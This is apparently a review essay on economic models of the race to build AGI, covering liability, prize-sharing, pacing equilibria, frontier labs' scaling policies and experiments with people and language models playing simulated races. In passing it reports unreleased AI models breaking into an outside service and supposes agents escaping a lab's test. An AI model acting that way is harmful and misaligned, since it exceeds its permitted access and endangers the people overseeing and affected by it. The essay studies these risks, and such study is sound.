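In the model, a single firm can also slow the race somewhat, because its competitors should slow down if it convincingly commits to more caution. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how large this effect might be with three equal labs. When all three race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the others slow only to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. If all three make the same cut, the risk falls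 to 6%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose 50%, so the differences between the cases matter more than the exact percentages. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

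### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that the size of a disaster has no effect on when competitors deploy. Two players can each deploy AGI at a cost I. It turns out aligned with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. An aligned AGI is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S that Tan expects to be close to zero. If AGI is misaligned, both players lose D. Their average payoffs are:

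- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

But the leader breaks even only when

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players there deploy while expecting a loss.

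Suppose π is 80%, S is 0, I is 8 and D is 100. Leading beats following once V passes 10, but the leader expects a loss until V reaches 35. The two players together expect a loss until V reaches 60, because a disaster harms both. If D doubles, the leader's break-even point rises to 60 but deployment still begins at 10, so the suicide region widens.

Tan points out that D stays in the comparison in a nuclear standoff, because a side that holds its fire can expect to survive. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

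The disaster term cancels only if the risk is the same whether a firm leads or follows. In the join-or-stay-out example, joining gains the firm an average of 0.375 in prize money and adds 5 points of risk, so a disaster cost above 7.5 keeps it out. If joining added only 1 point, the cost would have to exceed 39.5, and if it added nothing, no cost would be high enough. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the firm joins when doing so adds 4 points of risk but stays out when it adds 5. Tan's result is a limiting case that is approximately right only for a firm that changes the danger very little.

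D also matters again under his own assumption about safety research. A rival that would deploy some months later would have had longer to make its system safe. If π were 85% by then, following would carry an expected loss of 15 instead of 20, and a player would deploy first only when V exceeds 16.25. Doubling D raises that threshold to 22.5. The cancellation of D therefore describes two rivals who are ready at the same moment better than it describes the years before.

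Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters that people survive, will not slow the race, because the winner still takes everything. The example supports this if a warning shot makes the whole race look more dangerous. Raising both risks by 10 points, to 30% and 35%, only lowers the cost that keeps the second firm out from 7.5 to 6.5. If the firm instead learns that its own entry adds 10 points of risk rather than 5, that cost falls to 3.5. A company might be more likely to learn this from an accident with its own system than from a rival's.

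A firm may also race because it believes it is safer than its rival. If it gives itself an 80% chance of building aligned AGI and its rival 70%, Tan's formula adds a "saviour premium" of D × (0.80 − 0.70) to the value of leading. With D at 100, the premium is 10, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the firm would deploy even if AGI earned it nothing. The worse the firm thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to go first. Both firms can believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong.

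This belief seems to be common among the heads of AI companies. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose and reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk each think the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen concludes that their altruism is sincere. Even if he is right, sincere altruism speeds up the race in Tan's model.

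### Whether more competitors make the race safer

Cowen would like all the leading companies, including Meta and Google, to finish roughly level in a highly competitive market. That sounds dangerous by the reasoning in the NBER paper. But Polborn, one of that paper's three authors, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) finds that two rivals are the worst case and that more competitors make the outcome safer.

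In Polborn's model, each player decides how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger in the contest, but past some unknown limit it destroys everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the loosest player's choice. A stricter player would give up strength without protecting anybody, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction, set by the player who most wants to win.

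In Polborn's example, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a disaster. When a stronger technology gives only a moderate advantage, the risk of disaster in the safest equilibrium is about 7% with two players and 4% with five. When even a small advantage nearly decides the contest, the risk rises to 42% with two players and 32% with five. At the 42% risk, each of the two players has an expected loss of almost 0.4 times the loss from a disaster, although both would expect a small gain if they held back almost completely.

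A player who is slightly more reckless than its tied rivals improves its chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor is 1/4 for two players and 4/25 for five. The extra risk of dying does not shrink in the same way, because a player's own death is equally bad for it however many rivals it has. The result holds as long as the prize is no larger than the loss from a disaster.

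The number of firms has different effects in the two papers. In Polborn's, a new firm adds no danger of its own unless its restrictions are looser than every other firm's, and a firm that loosens its restrictions beyond the others' faces all of the added risk. In the NBER paper, adding firms splits a fixed pool of resources among more of them and shifts resources from safety to speed.

In Gan's model, the effect of adding labs depends on whether they share the same total danger or each add their own. If they share it, each lab counts a smaller part of it as more labs join, and research rises from 11% of computing power with two labs to 50% with three and 95%, the maximum, with four. If each lab adds a fixed danger of its own, competitive pressure peaks at three labs, and each lab may slow down beyond that. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs, because there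 are more labs where something can go wrong.

For AI, the effect of more competitors on risk depends largely on whether different companies' systems would fail for the same reason. If they all share a hidden flaw that appears at some level of ability, the risk depends on how far the most reckless company goes, as in Polborn's model. If disasters come from separate accidents, such as agents escaping from one company's test, each additional company adds another chance of disaster. Both kinds of failure are plausible, so Polborn's result is a weak reason to welcome more competitors, though a better reason to doubt that a race between only two companies is safe.

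### Liability and prize-sharing

A government can make unsafe deployment more expensive or make losing the race less bad. In the join-or-stay-out example, a small change of either kind keeps the second firm out. It stays out if every racer must pay a little more than 0.5 after a disaster, a tenth of the loss the disaster already causes it. It also stays out if it is guaranteed 16% of the prize when the rival wins safely.

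Tan's players need much stronger incentives to wait, because the danger they add does not deter them and because he wants them to wait until deployment has positive expected value for the two combined. He calculates that the leader's liability must be twice the cost of the disaster, or 200 in the numerical example, and admits that nobody could post such a sum. Under prize-sharing, the follower would have to receive about 42% of the prize. In his formula, however, the leader owes the liability only if the system proves misaligned, but he proposes that a company forfeit its deposit whenever it deploys without a safety certificate. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 40 has the same effect as a liability of 200.

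In the model from *Racing to the precipice*, sharing the prize reduces enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies that model to a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. In the two-team example, halving enmity doubled the leader's safety, from 0.3 to 0.6. A penalty as large as the prize for whoever causes a disaster would raise it to 0.8, if the winner still existed to pay it. In Polborn's model, either measure has to affect the player who is keenest to win, because the others follow that player. Doubling that player's loss from a disaster lowers the risk from 42% to 27% in the harsher two-player case. Making the contest less decisive, as sharing the prize would, can lower it to 7%.

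Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues propose other measures, including fewer competitors, binding commitments and a cautious public project, but their reasoning also bears on liability and prize-sharing. When there are more competitors than the critical number, a firm races because it would suffer the disaster even if it stayed out, and racing at least gives it a chance of winning. Guaranteeing a share of the prize to firms that stay out would therefore weaken its motive directly. Liability would do so only if it applied to firms that raced and not to those that had stopped.

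Gan's model allows a rough comparison of two remedies. When the risk from racing starts at 75%, it falls to 12% if the prize no longer depends on speed, and to 33% if each lab counts all the danger its own research adds, which is roughly what full liability would achieve. When the risk starts at 25%, it falls to about 10% with the first remedy and 8% with the second. Prize-sharing thus looks more useful in the more dangerous scenario, although halving the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain only lowers the risk from 75% to 49%.

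In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that liability alone is not enough for disasters that people would survive. In their model, two firms choose between deploying early and testing first, and they can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. A single firm has the right incentives if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it pays for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. For example, if consumers gain as much as the firm earns, it should pay for half the harm. When there is a rival, the advantage of being first can still make both firms deploy too soon, so the law would also have to reduce that advantage. Unlike Tan, they find that a high enough risk stops both firms from deploying early, because a firm that waits avoids its own liability.

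Tan wants the money deposited beforehand because no court can collect damages after an extinction. Prize-sharing depends on the winner keeping its promise. The promise is believable from a company with a larger market share, but much less so from one with the dominance Tan assumes, because nobody could force it to pay.

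## Racing and pacing when rivals watch each other

In most of the games so far, firms choose once, so a firm that breaks an understanding gains before its rival can respond. AI companies, however, can change their speed at any time, and each can see what the others release. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, the economists who also wrote *Racing to Ruin*, model this situation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Firms in this model can slow down, pause and resume whenever they like, whereas a firm that stopped in *Racing to Ruin* could not start again. The paper finds that two firms interested only in profit can sometimes keep each other to a safe pace without government involvement.

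### How the model works

At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety, which stands for alignment research or for how prepared institutions are, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, safety work takes two years to match one year of racing.

No disaster can happen while the more capable firm's capability stays at or below the safety level. Once it exceeds that level, both firms face a yearly risk of disaster, which may rise as the gap between capability and safety widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger comes from existing systems, so a pause doesn't remove it until safety catches up.

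A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, when two firms race side by side, each firm's profit grows by α − β a year. In this model, pacing means that both firms move at speed g, exactly as fast as safety advances. Each firm's profit then grows by g(α − β) a year, and neither faces any danger.

### When pacing can hold

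Joint racing therefore gives each firm extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β) a year in exchange for the hazard. Joint pacing is at least as good when

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose α is 10% a year, β is 4% and g is 0.5. Profits grow by 6% a year in a race and by 3% under pacing, so pacing is better once the hazard exceeds 3% a year. The rates in this and the other examples are invented unless the text attributes them to the paper. If the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give a race starting at the safety level the same value.

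In this model, unlike in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the condition that makes joint pacing better than joint racing also makes it an equilibrium. Suppose each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other speeds up. A firm that speeds up gets no head start, because its rival sees the change and follows at once. Both firms then race, and the first firm is worse off than if it had kept pacing. Below 3%, permanent pacing is impossible, because a firm that races gets at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does.

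But racing is also an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, or 5% a year in the example. A firm that slows to the pace of safety gives up 5 percentage points of growth from its own progress. It gets 2 points back only if its rival slows too, because the rival's progress then hurts it less. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only when the hazard is above 5%, and only for a firm that is ahead, because if the two are level, the rival's system creates the danger anyway.

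The table uses a discount rate of 10% and measures value in years of current profit.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 16.7 | Racing |
| 4% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 14.3 | 10.0 | Pacing |

Between 3% and 5%, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. The width of this range is (1 − g)β. The more each firm's progress hurts the other, the more easily they can get stuck in a race that neither wants.

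A leader can test whether its rival will cooperate without risking much. In one of the paper's examples, a firm slightly ahead slows to the pace of safety and lets the other catch up. If the rival keeps racing, the former leader resumes racing and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. If the rival paces too, the former leader is about 7% better off, by the paper's formulas. Slowing is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will pace. This requires far less trust than the forum post's game, because the firm can go back to racing if its rival doesn't cooperate.

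In this model, a leader loses little by letting its rival catch up, because a lead raises profits only somewhat and no firm ever wins outright. If the first company to reach superintelligence took everything, as Tan assumes, the same choice could halve the leader's chance of winning.

### Starting too late

Firms that have gone well past the safety level may keep racing even when the hazard is high enough to support pacing, because they would have to pause while safety caught up, with no growth in profits and the danger still present. In the example with a 4% hazard, two evenly matched firms will pause together if the wait is shorter than about two years and race if it is longer. At a 10% hazard, they would wait up to about seven years.

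Pacing therefore gets harder the longer firms have raced, which is an argument for slowing down early. In this model, even if alignment is many years behind capabilities, a profit-seeking company may decide that it's too late to slow down.

When one firm is behind, the pacing equilibrium requires restraint only from the leader. The follower races until it catches up. If the leader is above the safety level, it may race a little further and then pause, or race forever if safety is too far behind.

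### What moves the boundaries

Faster safety work favors pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall from 3% and 5% to 1.2% and 2%, because firms give up less growth by advancing only as fast as safety does. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because racing then widens the gap very slowly.

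A higher hazard also favors pacing. Patience does too, but only if the hazard grows with the gap, because the worst danger then comes later and impatient firms discount it.

The 3% threshold also depends heavily on assuming that racing makes profits grow by 6% a year. If racing doubled profits every year, the threshold would be about 35%. The model can't represent such a boom well, because it requires firms to discount the future faster than profits grow in a race. Still, rapid growth could keep profit-seeking firms racing at hazards that almost no one else would tolerate.

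The firms in the model, however, lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the harm to society. If a company's leaders thought a disaster was ten times as bad as losing all future profits, a hazard of roughly 0.3% a year would be enough to support pacing, instead of 3%. Executives who sincerely fear for everyone's lives should therefore be much more willing to pace than if they considered only their shareholders' interests.

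*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is less optimistic that safety work helps. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. Each can wait to learn more, deploy a weaker and safer version, or deploy a more powerful and riskier one. Making a given version safer can increase the total risk, because a state may then deploy a more powerful version than it otherwise would. Past a certain point, further safety improvements reduce the total risk, and that point comes sooner when the states are more hostile to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, firms also use safety progress to build more powerful systems, but they never exceed the level at which those systems are safe.

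### Hidden progress

In the setup so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, companies have internal models that the public doesn't know about. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. With this lag, a firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead before its rival reacts, and keeps that lead if both race afterwards.

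Firms can now sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough and the hazard is high enough. In the example, the longest lag at which they can sustain it is about nine months if the hazard is 3.1% a year, four years if it is 3.5%, and nine years if it is 4%. Above 5%, they can sustain pacing whatever the lag, and below 3% they can't sustain it at all. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

Those lags are long compared with the months for which an AI company might hold a model internally. But if profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the allowable lag would be less than four weeks at a hazard of 31% a year, about five months at 35% and eleven months at 40%. A delay can therefore prevent cooperation in a fast-moving industry even if it would hardly matter in a slower one.

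This part of the model assumes that internal systems are harmless until a firm deploys them. Unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which shows that the assumption is false. If internal systems are dangerous, a firm that cheats exposes its rival to a danger the rival can't see. It also exposes itself to risk before it earns anything from the new capability, so cheating is probably less tempting than the model implies.

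Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models and investigates their behavior. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access much like an employee's, without waiting for other companies, and that the White House accord advocates similar steps across the industry. This can reassure rivals that Anthropic isn't secretly racing, but it gives Anthropic no information about its rivals. Evaluators also shorten the lag only if their findings reach competitors. An evaluator that reports privately to the company it works in, or to a government, may make that company safer without making its rivals more willing to slow down.

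In its November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complained about not knowing its rivals' standards and proposed a starting point for shared ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, shared standards could help each firm tell whether the others had moved past the safety level, which is hard to judge if every company measures safety differently.

More information made the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where teams can't respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm that sees its rival pacing has a reason to keep pacing, and a firm thinking of cheating knows that its rival will notice.

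Stafford and colleagues' results suggest that what rivals learn about each other matters, although they don't study secrecy. They compare a technology race to a footrace. Runners who are level may not risk cheating, and runners far behind give up, but a runner slightly too far back to win fairly may cut a corner. In their model, a capable and hostile laggard takes the biggest risks and may push the leader into taking more. Learning that it is just behind could therefore make such a laggard more reckless. Fudenberg and Koh's model excludes this possibility by assuming that only the leader's system creates danger.

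### What the companies promise

Companies have also published policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its central commitment, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic had begun to consider rivals by then. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a footnote from the October 2024 version about another developer passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures.

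In the example, Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that a firm can safely promise to pace regardless of what its rival does if the hazard is above 5%, because the rival then also does best to pace. At 4%, the rival would respond to that promise by racing. After subtracting the hazard, its profits grow by 4% a year if it races past the firm that made the promise, and by 3% if it paces too. Between 3% and 5%, a firm does better to make a conditional promise, to pace for as long as its rival does.

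Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its original commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its protections against chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry and won't promise to do alone. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, contains an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

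The appendix commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress by automating research. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own risks, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay as long as that takes. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safety measure a competitor adopts,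 if it can do so at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay to do this.

If Anthropic is level with a careless rival, neither of its commitments to delay applies. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and it clarified in an April revision that it could do so.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors assures them that if they hold back, Anthropic will too. In a stag hunt, that assurance can be enough for everyone to hold back. But the promise applies only if every competitor at the frontier is careful, so one careless company can release Anthropic from its promise to the others. It also requires "strong evidence", which sounds like a higher standard than the 63% confidence that was enough for a pause in one case of the forum post's game. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario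 applies.

Anthropic's promise to use a lead for safety partly resembles the leader's behavior in the pacing equilibrium. In the model, the leader waits for its rival, and then the two pace together. Anthropic's promise, however, lapses once the rival is close, and after that Anthropic's restraint depends on evidence about the rival's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity until it has sufficient safeguards. At the "Critical" level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced that version, says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the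 risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This is an exit, because it frees OpenAI from part of its own rule when a rival misbehaves. A threat would commit the company to doing something the rival wanted to avoid, as in the model, where each firm races forever if the other speeds up. An exit can also deter a rival if the rival expects the company to use it and would be worse off as a result. But OpenAI's conditions make that less likely, because OpenAI would keep stronger safeguards than its careless rival, and the rival could expect to keep some of the advantage it gained from weaker ones. Anthropic's statement that it might pause anyway should reassure the public, but it has the same drawback, because a rival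 could infer that Anthropic may not retaliate if it races.

Exit clauses can also spread carelessness. If several companies had a clause like OpenAI's, one reckless competitor could allow all of them to lower their safeguards to just above its level, each judging that its own change added little to the total risk. The least careful company would then largely determine how careful the others were, as in Polborn's model. The requirement to stay more protective than the reckless competitor limits the damage only as long as that competitor doesn't get worse.

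The two companies' clauses also have different triggers. OpenAI's applies only once a rival has released a system, which is after the lag that makes pacing fragile. Anthropic's covers models that competitors will soon develop, so it can apply earlier, but a rival's upcoming model is much harder to verify than a released one.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in August this year OpenAI was rewriting the framework, had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, its strictest threshold, and that the release would come with stronger safeguards. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 rules, which include the exception for rivals.

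Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic's change made cooperation harder. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, favors honesty about a company's constraints over commitments it wouldn't keep, but warns that other firms may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. That concern is most serious when racing and pacing are both equilibria, because each firm's choice then depends on what it expects the others to do. If one firm withdraws a promise before a rival has tested it, other firms have less reason to believe the next one.

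Anthropic has since done more than its written commitments require. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models, in addition to the six-week training delay. Amodei called the delays costly and described the steps as voluntary and unilateral. Giving up revenue without waiting for rivals is better evidence of a company's intentions than a clause that may never apply, although six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with the pause Anthropic originally promised.

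The existing clauses deal mainly with safeguards, whereas pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires firms to agree on speed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its October roadmap that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to cover the pace of development, and it plans to publish a policy framework on pace by mid-January.

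## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

The models so far assume that firms weigh their payoffs correctly and act on the result. Researchers have tested this assumption against real behavior in two kinds of experiment. In one, players race for a prize and can go faster by accepting a risk. In the other, a group loses money unless its members together do enough to prevent a disaster.

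### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one anonymous rival. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Each player got 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

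From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

The winner, but not the loser, could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

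Two players who always choose safe get 59 points each on average, 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. Two who always choose unsafe get an average of 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the maximum risk. Two safe players score higher than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. The table shows average points, calculated from the paper's formulas, for players who never change their choice. It also shows the share of unsafe choices people made from the second round on.

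| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

For such players, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between 13% and about 51%, and a stag hunt between about 51% and 92%. The 60% and 90% versions are both stag hunts, but at 60% a player should choose safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough. Safety is therefore risk-dominant at 90% but not at 60%.

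People hardly responded to this difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting data, that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the players were not. Players at 10% chose unsafe more often, but the researchers ran that version later, with a different mix of nationalities, and the difference is not statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics. The players' appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices either.

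Some unsafe play makes sense even when the risk is 90%, because players could switch between rounds. Against a rival who always chooses safe, a single unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's average score from 59 points to about 99. But this can't justify choosing unsafe more than half the time. A winner who chose unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

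### Copying a rival and falling behind

The rival's previous choice predicted people's choices better than the size of the risk did. Among players who had chosen safe in the previous round of a close race, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe. In the preregistered model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the ratio is only 1.3 and falls just short of statistical significance. So part of the apparent copying may come from differences between pairs.

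The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. If tied players chose unsafe half the time then, players one step ahead would do so about 43% of the time and players one step behind about 57%. The effect is barely significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers looked for it only after their original predictions had failed. Players who were ahead and had just chosen unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

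These results fit the idea that one company's carelessness makes its rivals more careless, as happens in Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium. Every player had a rival, so the results do not show how much competition adds to risk-taking. A version in which people developed the technology alone would have provided a baseline.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People made the unsafe choice 56% of the time.

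GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%, but it reached that average differently. When Pham and colleagues predicted each choice from five facts about the race, the rival's previous move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Individual models were also much more uniform than people. People produced all eleven of the common patterns the researchers identified in the opening rounds, while Claude Opus 5 produced two. Opus 5 also responded to risk far more sharply than people did, nearly always choosing unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

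Pham and colleagues then ran races with three, four and five companies, all played by copies of either GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano made it between 84% and 87% of the time. These figures are weak evidence on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs also changed with the number of companies. When every company makes the safe choice, each earns 1 point a round with two companies, a third of a point with three and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five.

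Position in the race mattered for only one of the two models, GPT-5-nano, which chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place. For GPT-5.4-nano the rates were 84%, 85% and 86%. When the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as run by someone who liked risk, the order reversed, with leaders choosing the unsafe option 63% of the time and those in last place 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe moves put a company in front, so reckless companies are overrepresented among the leaders. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners had chosen the unsafe option 16 percentage points more often than losers.

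A sentence describing the executive's taste for risk affected the models' choices more than anything in the race did. Changing the description from most cautious to boldest raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents make such decisions, the companies' instructions could matter more than the agents' competitive position. This sensitivity is also a reason not to use language models as substitutes for executives in these experiments.

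Another reason comes from *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), in which six players started with 40 units each and had ten rounds to pay into a common pool. If the pool fell short of 120 units, everyone risked losing all their remaining money. Reaching the target is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is at least one half. Four of the five language models tested paid roughly a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even when the risk was zero and the money was wasted. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

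Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took part in both studies. It chose the unsafe option in 63% to 84% of its moves in the race, but contributed exactly its fair share in almost every shared-disaster game. The games differ in too many ways to show that sharing the risk made it cooperate. Players in the shared-disaster game also read in the prompt that the group "must" reach its target, although replacing that wording with neutral terms barely changed this model's contributions.

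### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Experiments on climate cooperation have a longer history of studying how people act when they face a shared disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05, but if the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, though neither was binding.

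When the students knew that they needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, eight of ten groups avoided it. When they knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups contributed 77 chips on average, and only one of ten reduced the chance of the loss at all, from 100% to 93%.

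The average threshold was 150 in both cases, but the effect of holding back a single chip differed. Suppose a group is about to contribute exactly 150 chips. If everyone knows the threshold is 150, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95 (the €1 price minus the €0.05 the chip would have earned the student) and loses €15 for certain. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, holding back the chip raises the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which costs the student €0.15 on average. The student is then better off holding it back, even though the group loses by it, because each expensive chip contributed is worth €2 to the ten members together.

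Contributing is worthwhile for an individual only if the loss divided by the width of the range is at least €0.95, so the range can be no wider than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by adding three narrower ranges with the same average.

| Threshold | Average cost to a student of withholding one needed chip | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
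|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 154 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 113 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss, but no group had any chance with a range of 140 to 160. Uncertainty also made promises less reliable. When students knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, but only 18% did so when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

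Better information can arrive in time to help, but it has to be precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played for ten rounds. Nine of ten groups contributed $120 when they knew that this was the threshold, compared with three of ten when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Some groups learned halfway through that the range was narrower. Seven of ten reached $120 after hearing that the threshold was between $108 and $132, but only four of ten after hearing that it was between $84 and $156. With so few groups, even the difference between seven and three is not statistically significant, although the groups with the more precise warning contributed significantly more in the second half.

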